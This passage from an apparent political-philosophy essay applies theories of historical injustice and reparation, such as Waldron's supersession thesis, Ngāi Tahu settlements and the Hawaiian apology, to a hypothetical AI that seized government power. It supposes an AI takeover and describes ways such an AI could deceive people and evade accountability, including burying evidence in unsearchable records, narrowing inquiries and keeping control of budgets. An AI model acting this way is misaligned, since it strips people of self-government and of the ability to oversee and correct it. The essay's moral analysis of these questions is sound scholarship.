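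A looser account of causation would help them, but it would make wrongdoers liable for far too much. On that account, an event is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of events that was enough to produce the effect. Lambrecht imagines someone who wrongly parks across a neighbour's drive, so that the neighbour has to take the bus to work and is injured when terrorists attack it. The parking contributed to the injuries, but it seems absurd to make the driver pay for them.

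People with a wrong-based claim don't have to trace any of this. Those who lost their votes in year 0 can say that the AI wronged them then, whatever else would have happened since. Lambrecht suggests working out what the AI owes them by looking at what made the act wrong. On one popular view, the continuity thesis, the reasons against doing a wrong are also the reasons for repairing it. You had a reason to leave my bicycle under my control, so if you steal it, you have a reason to return it to my control and to pay for the buses I had to take.

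After an AI takeover, this view brings reparation close to restitution. The seizure was wrong because it took away people's control over their government, and money alone does not restore that control. Lambrecht mentions that Simmons distinguishes returning the exact object of a right from restoring the right itself. Regime reversion and popular-sovereignty reversion differ in a similar way. Changed circumstances may well rule out reinstating the Danish cabinet of year 0, but the changes would have to be far more drastic to rule out giving Danes control of anything.

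Lambrecht's argument fits year 40 better than year 80, when nearly everyone who was alive at the seizure would be dead. Their grandchildren would have to show that the seizure wronged them too, or rely on claims they inherited.

### Whether Waldron's account of compensation holds together

In 2024, Meyer and Waligore argued that a crucial claim in Waldron's account of compensation doesn't work, and that it would produce many more claims based on the past than he realizes. They also think it conflicts with his long-held view that justice should look mainly to the future and to present costs.

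In the waterhole story, the Fs may go on drinking because stopping would cause them hardship. But if their grandchildren also have to pay for the invasion, with decades of interest, the payments could cause them as much hardship as giving up part of the water. If present need can defeat the Gs' claim to have the waterhole to themselves, Waldron has to explain why it can't defeat their claim to the money.

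He could say that people need water immediately but a debt can be paid over time, so the Fs' grandchildren could pay in instalments. He might also appeal to people's expectations. Loewe, in *Compensation and Overcoming of Historical Injustice*, argues that Waldron gives too little attention to expectations that citizens have formed over time with the state's backing, even though they strengthen the case for supersession. A family whose title the courts have always upheld expects to keep its house. Losing the house would hurt the family far more than a small rise in everyone's taxes to compensate the earlier owners. These replies explain why compensation may be easier to bear than restitution, but they also commit Waldron to making innocent people pay for an old wrong, possibly for generations.

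The conflict is weaker after an AI takeover, because the debtor in year 80 may still be the AI that seized power. Making it pay would not burden innocent descendants unless the money came from taxes on its subjects.

Meyer and Waligore also notice a kind of loss that Waldron doesn't discuss. Without the waterhole, the Gs may have missed opportunities, such as planting an orchard, and losses of that kind can last long after the drought. Meyer and Waligore suggest that Waldron may think such claims hopeless because nobody can know what the Gs would have chosen. After a takeover, these losses could be enormous, and nobody could calculate them. They would include political parties that nobody founded and reforms that voters never got to try.

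They think Waldron's account makes most sense if supersession is sometimes partial, with changed circumstances weakening or altering a claim without ending it. If the changes of year 40 in the ledger removed only 70 percent of people's claim to govern themselves, the AI would still be wronging them to the extent of the other 30 percent. Charges of 30 units a year would continue, adding about 1,810 units by year 80. Waldron's rule that the charges stop at supersession works neatly only when supersession is complete.

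### Partial, dormant and final supersession

Meyer and Waligore also ask how long supersession lasts. After the drought, the Fs might have a right to share the waterhole only until another one appears, and would then have to leave. This is dormant supersession, because the Gs' claim to have the waterhole to themselves can revive. Supersession is final if the old claim can never revive. That might happen if everyone became so attached to the place over several generations that expelling anyone would be wrong, even with plenty of water elsewhere. Either kind might also be partial, so that the Gs would have to share the water but still have a right to better terms, such as first place in the queue.

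The political theorist Julio Montero gives a reason to think the Gs' claim survives. He writes about the Qom, an Indigenous people in Argentina, and draws on Kant's idea that people can have provisional rights to land before they live under a common legal order. He thinks Argentina should respect the rights that Indigenous peoples held before colonization, as long as everyone in the country gets a basic minimum of justice. Like Reibold, he separates use from ownership, so the Fs' need may let them drink the Gs' water without making them its owners. They may owe the Gs compensation, and may have to move if they become able to meet their needs elsewhere.

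Waldron objects to critics who seem to think that, even after something like full supersession, the Fs' rights must always be worth a little less because of the invasion or because the Gs were there first. He has a point about the water itself. A girl born to the Fs thirty years after the invasion gets just as thirsty as a girl born to the Gs, and it would be unfair to give her a smaller ration for life because of what her grandparents did. But both girls could have the same ration while the Gs still owned the waterhole, so his objection doesn't answer Montero.

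On Montero's view, people's need for the AI could at most entitle it to use certain powers, such as rationing electricity in a shortage or ordering a quarantine. The right to govern would still belong to the people, as a house still belongs to its owner while a tenant lives there. Waldron's refusal of a discount does not help the AI much either, because it protects innocent people with ordinary needs, and the AI is not innocent and does not need the office. Even an AI with all the rights of an ordinary government would normally have to face elections.

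Partial supersession would mean dividing the AI's powers. The AI might keep the final say over power grids and vaccine production, where a mistake could kill millions, while an elected assembly took over taxes, schools and courts. Or the assembly might govern everything, and the AI could veto only steps that would cause mass deaths. Either arrangement would need regular review, because the AI's share of power depends on what people can't yet do safely.

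Dormant supersession would mean that the AI may govern only until people can do so again. It would be like a regent ruling for a child king. A regent may have nearly all the king's powers, but holds them on the king's behalf and has to give them up when the king comes of age. The king doesn't need the regent's permission or a new argument for having the throne. In the meantime, the regent should have the king educated, since keeping him illiterate to stay in power would be usurpation, and should avoid decisions that the king could never reverse.

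This view needs a test for when people "can" govern again. The test should again be a threshold of basic competence, because if people had to govern as well as the AI does, their claim might never revive. If an honest training programme would have brought them to that threshold by year 60, the AI's excuse ends in year 60, whether or not it ran the programme. In the ledger, the yearly charge of 100 units would then resume and add about 2,430 units by year 80.

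Final supersession fits claims to restore the old regimes, which few people in year 80 would want back. It may also fit claims to restore some of the old borders, if whole cities have grown up across them. A people's claim to choose its own government is much harder to end for good. People would have to become permanently unable to govern themselves, for example through a lasting loss of mental capacity. If the AI had caused that, it would have committed a new wrong worse than the seizure.

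## How acknowledgment and repair could be carried out

Even on Waldron's view, some claims would outlast supersession, and somebody would have to meet them. No government has made amends for a seizure as large as an AI takeover, but New Zealand has spent decades settling claims over Māori land, and the United States has apologized for its part in overthrowing the Hawaiian kingdom.

### Land and money in New Zealand

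The Waitangi Tribunal describes itself as a permanent commission of inquiry with some features of a court. Its members, up to twenty Māori and non-Māori experts, hear evidence from claimants and the Crown, then report on whether the Crown has breached the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi. When Parliament set it up in 1975, it could examine only current government actions. In 1985 Parliament allowed it to examine actions going back to 1840, and hundreds of historical claims followed. It can make binding decisions about certain Crown forests, railway land and land held by state-owned companies, but on most other matters it can only make recommendations.

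A government can ignore the Waitangi Tribunal. In July 2026 the Tribunal urged the Crown to pause its plan to change the treaty clauses in New Zealand's laws, according to Tukaki's *Waitangi Tribunal Calls for Immediate Halt to Treaty Clause Reforms* (2026). Tukaki's *MAD END-OF-TERM TIRITI DASH* (2026) reports that there were three new bills on treaty references by September. That month ACT, one of the governing parties, promised to abolish the Tribunal once it had finished its historical inquiries, arguing that it meddles in the policies of elected governments. *Abolishing the Waitangi Tribunal and Cuts at Archives New Zealand* (2026), in the history newsletter Unsettling, responds that Parliament created the Tribunal to look at current policy.

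The *Deed of Settlement* (1997) between Te Runanga o Ngai Tahu and the Crown settled the tribe's claims over the Crown's nineteenth-century land purchases. The parties signed it in November, and Parliament made it law the next year. In the deed, the Crown apologizes in Māori and then in English. It admits that it acted unconscionably, failed to set aside enough land for the tribe, and kept Ngāi Tahu poor for generations by failing to act in good faith. It also acknowledges that the tribe had been seeking redress for nearly 150 years.

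The settlement was worth NZ$170 million, according to *The Waitangi Tribunal claim*, in the official encyclopedia Te Ara. The deed records Ngāi Tahu's estimate that it lost at least NZ$20 billion, so the tribe recovered about 0.85 percent of its estimated loss. The historian Martin Fisher told the NZ Herald that estimates put every treaty settlement below 1 percent of the value of what the Crown improperly acquired. The Crown also paid Ngāi Tahu interest, but only from October 1996. On Waldron's 2022 account of compensation, interest would have accumulated from the time of the purchases.

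Ngāi Tahu also received the Crown's interest in some high-country sheep stations (the tribe gave or leased parts of them back), first refusal on certain Crown land, and the right to use 72 seasonal camping sites. Under the deed, the tribe was to receive title to Aoraki/Mount Cook, the country's highest mountain, and then give the mountain back to the Crown. The gift is more than a ceremony because it makes sense only if the mountain was Ngāi Tahu's to give.

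One clause keeps Ngāi Tahu's share at 16.1 percent of the real value of all treaty settlements, so the tribe gets more when other tribes do. The two sides have often disagreed about what counts towards the total, and an arbitrator has ruled sometimes for the Crown and sometimes for Ngāi Tahu. The payments listed in Te Tari Whakatau's *Ngāi Tahu* (2025) add up to about NZ$406 million, more than twice the original sum. (Te Tari Whakatau is the government office that negotiates settlements.)

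By April 2025 the Crown had transferred NZ$2.738 billion under about 80 settlements, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Auditor-General's overview*. Te Tari Whakatau's *Our Annual Report* (2025) lists 101 deeds signed by March 2025, with about 50 remaining. Te Tari Whakatau's *12-Month Progress Report* (2026) lists three more signings in the year to June 2026.

The Office of the Auditor-General found that every audited organisation with commitments under the settlement deeds had trouble meeting some of them as intended. Te Puni Kōkiri's *Whole of System (Core Crown) Report on Treaty Settlement Delivery 2025* (2025) gives a more positive picture, with 83.3 percent of commitments complete or on track in July 2025, up from 76.7 percent a year earlier, but agencies assess their own progress. The bodies that manage settlements for the tribes described mixed progress and said that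 holding agencies to their commitments took a lot of time and money.

### An apology for the overthrow of a government

The New Zealand settlements mostly concern land, but Hawaii also lost its government. In January 1893 a group led by businessmen and lawyers of American and European descent overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani, while about 160 American sailors and marines stood guard in Honolulu. President Grover Cleveland, who took office that March, decided that the United States had done wrong and tried to restore the queen, but the new rulers refused to step down. In 1898, under Cleveland's successor, the United States annexed the islands and took over about 1.8 million acres of crown and government land without paying Native Hawaiians.

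In 1993 Congress passed a resolution, signed by President Clinton, that apologizes to Native Hawaiians for the overthrow and for depriving them of self-determination. It recounts what the American minister and the troops did, and acknowledges that Native Hawaiians never directly gave up their claims to sovereignty or to their national lands. The resolution is a thorough public statement of the wrong, but it returned neither land nor power, and its last section says that it is not meant to settle any claim against the United States.

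In 2008 Hawaii's Supreme Court relied on the apology resolution to stop the state from selling any of the former crown and government land it held, about 1.2 million acres, until Native Hawaiians' claims were resolved. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Hawaii v. Office of Hawaiian Affairs* (2009). Justice Samuel Alito wrote that Congress does not create rights with words like "apologizes" and "acknowledges", and that the resolution's historical preamble could not alter the state's title. The state could still protect the land under its own law, and later that year its legislature required a two-thirds vote in both houses for most sales.

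An AI could publish an equally frank account of year 0 and go on ruling as before. The account would still have some value, because people could cite it later and the AI could hardly deny what it had done. The account would also have to make clear whom the AI had wronged. The 1993 resolution apologizes only to Native Hawaiians, although the queen's many subjects of other ancestry also lost their government.

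### Whether official apologies change anything

Apologies between individuals seem to help. Ryan Fehr, Michele Gelfand and Monisha Nag reviewed 175 studies of forgiveness, with about 26,000 participants, in *The Road to Forgiveness* (2010). They found a correlation of 0.42 between apology and forgiveness, which is fairly strong for psychology. Some of that correlation may be because people who apologize also tend to behave better in other ways.

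Apologies between groups have worked less well in experiments. *What Happens When Groups Say Sorry* (2008), by Catherine Philpot and Matthew Hornsey, reported four experiments about wrongs that another group had done to the participants' own. People who read an apology were more satisfied and thought the offenders more remorseful than people who read none, but they were no more willing to forgive. Michael Wohl, Hornsey and Shannon Bennett suggested in 2012 that this is because people tend to doubt that outsiders can feel complex emotions such as remorse. In some of their experiments, an apology expressing such emotions led to less forgiveness than one expressing simpler emotions, apparently because people trusted it less.

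Later research has not found an easy way round this. In *Embodied Remorse* (2020), Hornsey, Wohl and colleagues reported that physical displays such as kneeling improved people's reactions to public apologies but had a negligible effect on forgiveness. Results are better for approval. In survey experiments in Japan and the United States, published in 2021, Risa Kitagawa and Jonathan Chu found that an apology raised approval in the country that received it, though it annoyed some people in the country that gave it.

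Most of these experiments measure how people react to a short text within a few minutes, so the results may not apply well to people who have waited decades for an apology. In *The Apology*, Te Rūnanga o Ngāi Tahu calls an apology the first step in healing and says that for some members it was the most important part of the settlement. This is the tribal authority's own view, not a survey result. Forgiveness may also be the wrong thing to measure, because someone who wants the truth on record can value an apology without forgiving anybody, and a wrongdoer owes an apology whether or not it brings forgiveness.

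### Recognition on the ruler's terms

Glen Coulthard, a Yellowknives Dene political theorist, thinks this kind of repair can strengthen the ruler. In *Red Skin, White Masks* (2014) he argues that when Canada recognises Indigenous peoples through land settlements and self-government agreements, it decides what to recognise and keeps the final say. He draws on Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and anticolonial writer, who thought colonised people could come to want the kind of recognition their rulers were willing to grant. Coulthard also objects that Canada borrowed the language of reconciliation from countries like South Africa, where a regime had ended. Canada had no such transition, so officials could speak of reconciliation only by treating colonialism as something in the past, and Indigenous people who were still angry seemed to be failing to get over it. He would rather they rebuild their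 own political and economic life on their land than seek the state's approval.

After a takeover, the AI might hold an annual day of remembrance, pay every former voter a pension, and consult an elected council that it could overrule. People might gradually come to ask for larger pensions instead of power.

But refusing partial repair also has drawbacks. Ngāi Tahu had about 29,000 registered members at the time of its settlement and now has more than 90,000, and it manages assets of NZ$2.45 billion, according to Te Rūnanga o Ngāi Tahu's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). It has spent some of its money on rebuilding its meeting places and reviving its language. This doesn't show that NZ$170 million was a fair sum, but a people with money, staff and a language of its own is better placed to press for more. Whoever owes repair should therefore pay what they can now, even if it is only a little.

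How well compensation repairs a wrong depends a lot on what people have to give up to get it. The Ngāi Tahu deed states that it doesn't diminish the treaty or the tribe's *rangatiratanga* (chiefly authority), but it permanently settles the historical claims for less than a hundredth of the tribe's estimate. That final settlement partly supports Coulthard's worry. An AI that offered compensation only to people who gave up their claim to a vote would be buying that claim, and they could hardly bargain freely when it controls everything else they need.

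### Six steps for an AI ruler

Suppose that in year 40 the AI decides to make amends. It should open its records first, because nobody can judge an apology or set a payment without knowing what happened. The records would need to cover its plans for the seizure, its reasoning at the time and how each victim died. As East Germany collapsed, officers of its secret police, the Stasi, tore up files by hand until protesters occupied their offices, and archivists were left with some 16,000 sacks of scraps. An AI could hide evidence without destroying it, by releasing so many records that only an AI could search them and then offering to do the searching. People would therefore need search tools that the AI had not built.

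The AI would then have to say what it did wrong. The Crown's apology to Ngāi Tahu is a fair model because it lists specific failures and links the tribe's poverty to them. The most likely evasion would be to apologize for something smaller, such as the deaths and disruption of year 0, and leave out the seizure itself. An AI that apologized for the seizure but immediately described how much living standards had risen would still be defending what it did.

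The next step would be an independent inquiry, which would have to meet the conditions for a fair judge and be able to inspect the AI's internal workings as well as its documents. The Waitangi Tribunal shows that an inquiry can be thorough and still leave the government free to do as it likes. It also shows how a government might limit an inquiry to the past. Te Tari Whakatau defines historical treaty claims as those about what the Crown did before 21 September 1992. ACT wants the Tribunal to finish its inquiries into those claims and then close, which would stop it from examining what the government does today. An AI might likewise welcome an inquiry into year 0 only if it did not examine why there were still no elections in year 40.

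Compensation is awkward when the ruler controls the whole economy. If the AI pays its subjects out of taxes, they are compensating themselves. If it creates the money, prices may rise until the payment is worth much less. It could instead hand over things that it uses and controls, such as computing centres, mines and power stations, to trusts that people elect. The trusts could charge the AI rent and share out the proceeds, giving more to those who were denied a vote for longer. This would also return some of the control that the AI took. On the model of the Ngāi Tahu clause, people could have a fixed share of the AI's assets instead of a fixed sum, with an arbitrator to settle disputes. These measures would fail if the AI could overrule the arbitrator or take back what it had handed over.

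Rebuilding people's capacity to govern would take longest. When Belgium left the Congo in 1960, the country had fewer than thirty university graduates and no Congolese army officers. The army mutinied within a week, and the government soon fell apart. So the AI would need to reopen the schools of public administration well before it handed over any ministry. Courses alone wouldn't be enough, because people learn to govern partly by making decisions that matter, including bad ones. If the AI corrected every mistake before anyone noticed, graduates would never be responsible for the results of their decisions.

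The last step is returning the powers themselves. A staged return can leave out the powers that matter most, as Britain's did in India. Under the Government of India Act 1919, Indian ministers in the provinces took charge of education, public health and agriculture, while British governors and their appointed councillors kept finance and the police. The ministers were responsible for schools they often had no money to build. Similarly, an AI could give an assembly control of schools and hospitals but keep control of the budget. Even if the AI transferred every ministry, it might still be able to take them all back quickly. To prevent that, people would eventually need control of the machines the AI runs on.

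Before then, one useful sign that the assembly was governing would be whether the AI carried out an assembly decision it had openly called a mistake. If the assembly always agreed with the AI, nobody could tell which of them was governing. On the view that the AI's rule is at best a dormant supersession, the AI also owes people the return of power as soon as they can govern, so it could not fairly ask for gratitude or concessions in exchange.

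### Whether an AI can be sorry

Someone who apologizes usually admits a wrong, expresses regret and promises not to do it again. An AI could make the admission and the promise whether or not it had feelings. Regret is more doubtful, since nobody knows whether an AI can feel it. Wohl and his colleagues found that people doubt the remorse of human outsiders, so they will probably doubt a machine's remorse even more.

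But the Crown has no feelings either, and Ngāi Tahu did not need it to have any. A government's apology is a public commitment that binds later officials, and courts and voters can sometimes enforce it. An AI's apology could work the same way if anyone could hold the AI to its word. In the running example nobody can, so people would have to judge the apology's sincerity by what the AI gave up.

In *Hamlet*, Claudius murders the king, takes his crown, and later asks whether a man can "be pardoned and retain the offence". He can't bring himself to give up the throne, and he realizes that his prayers are useless. The Fs at the waterhole, by contrast, could apologize sincerely and go on drinking, because they would die otherwise. An AI that apologizes but stays in power when it could safely hand it over is much more like Claudius.

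People's trust would be a poor test of whether an AI's apology was sincere. In *Lying About Lying* (2023), Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard had 341 people online drive a simulated car, supposedly rushing a friend to hospital. A robotic assistant falsely told them that its sensors had detected police ahead, so that they would slow down. Afterwards it gave one of several responses. None fully restored trust, but a bare "I'm sorry" did better than apologies that admitted the deception, probably because many people who heard it never realized the assistant had lied. An AI that apologized to win trust would therefore have a reason to leave out the worst of what it had done.

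### What the developers would owe

In the variant where a company launched the takeover, some of the planners would still be alive in year 40, when an engineer who was thirty-five in year 0 would be seventy-five. The most valuable thing they could offer would be information, including how they designed the AI and whether any way of restraining it remains. Their evidence would also help to check the AI's own account. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission could grant amnesty to people who fully disclosed politically motivated crimes, and it granted 849 of about 7,100 applications. A similar bargain might be worth making with the planners, though it would deny some victims' families a trial.

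They should also give up whatever they gained from the takeover and pay compensation from their own wealth, even though this would cover only a tiny part of the loss. Staff who knew nothing of the plan would owe much less, perhaps only their testimony and any shares that had made them rich.

The firm could still owe money after the planners were dead. In 2000 the German government and German companies set up a fund of about 10 billion marks, each paying half, for people whom the Nazis had used as forced labourers. It paid more than 1.6 million survivors. Some of the companies that contributed had not existed during the war. In return, German industry gained some protection from lawsuits in American courts. Most of the forced labourers had died by then, so the delay had saved the firms a great deal of money. A company that waited until year 80 to compensate surviving voters would save nearly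 all of the compensation it owed, which is a good reason to make it pay interest and to let heirs claim.

In the basic example, the AI seized power without anyone planning it. Developers who had ignored warnings that it might do so would still be seriously at fault and would owe compensation for their negligence. Developers who had taken every known precaution would not be to blame, but they would know more about the system than anyone else and ought to help people deal with it. Similarly, a driver who hits a child who has run into the road may have done nothing wrong, but he still has to stop and call an ambulance.
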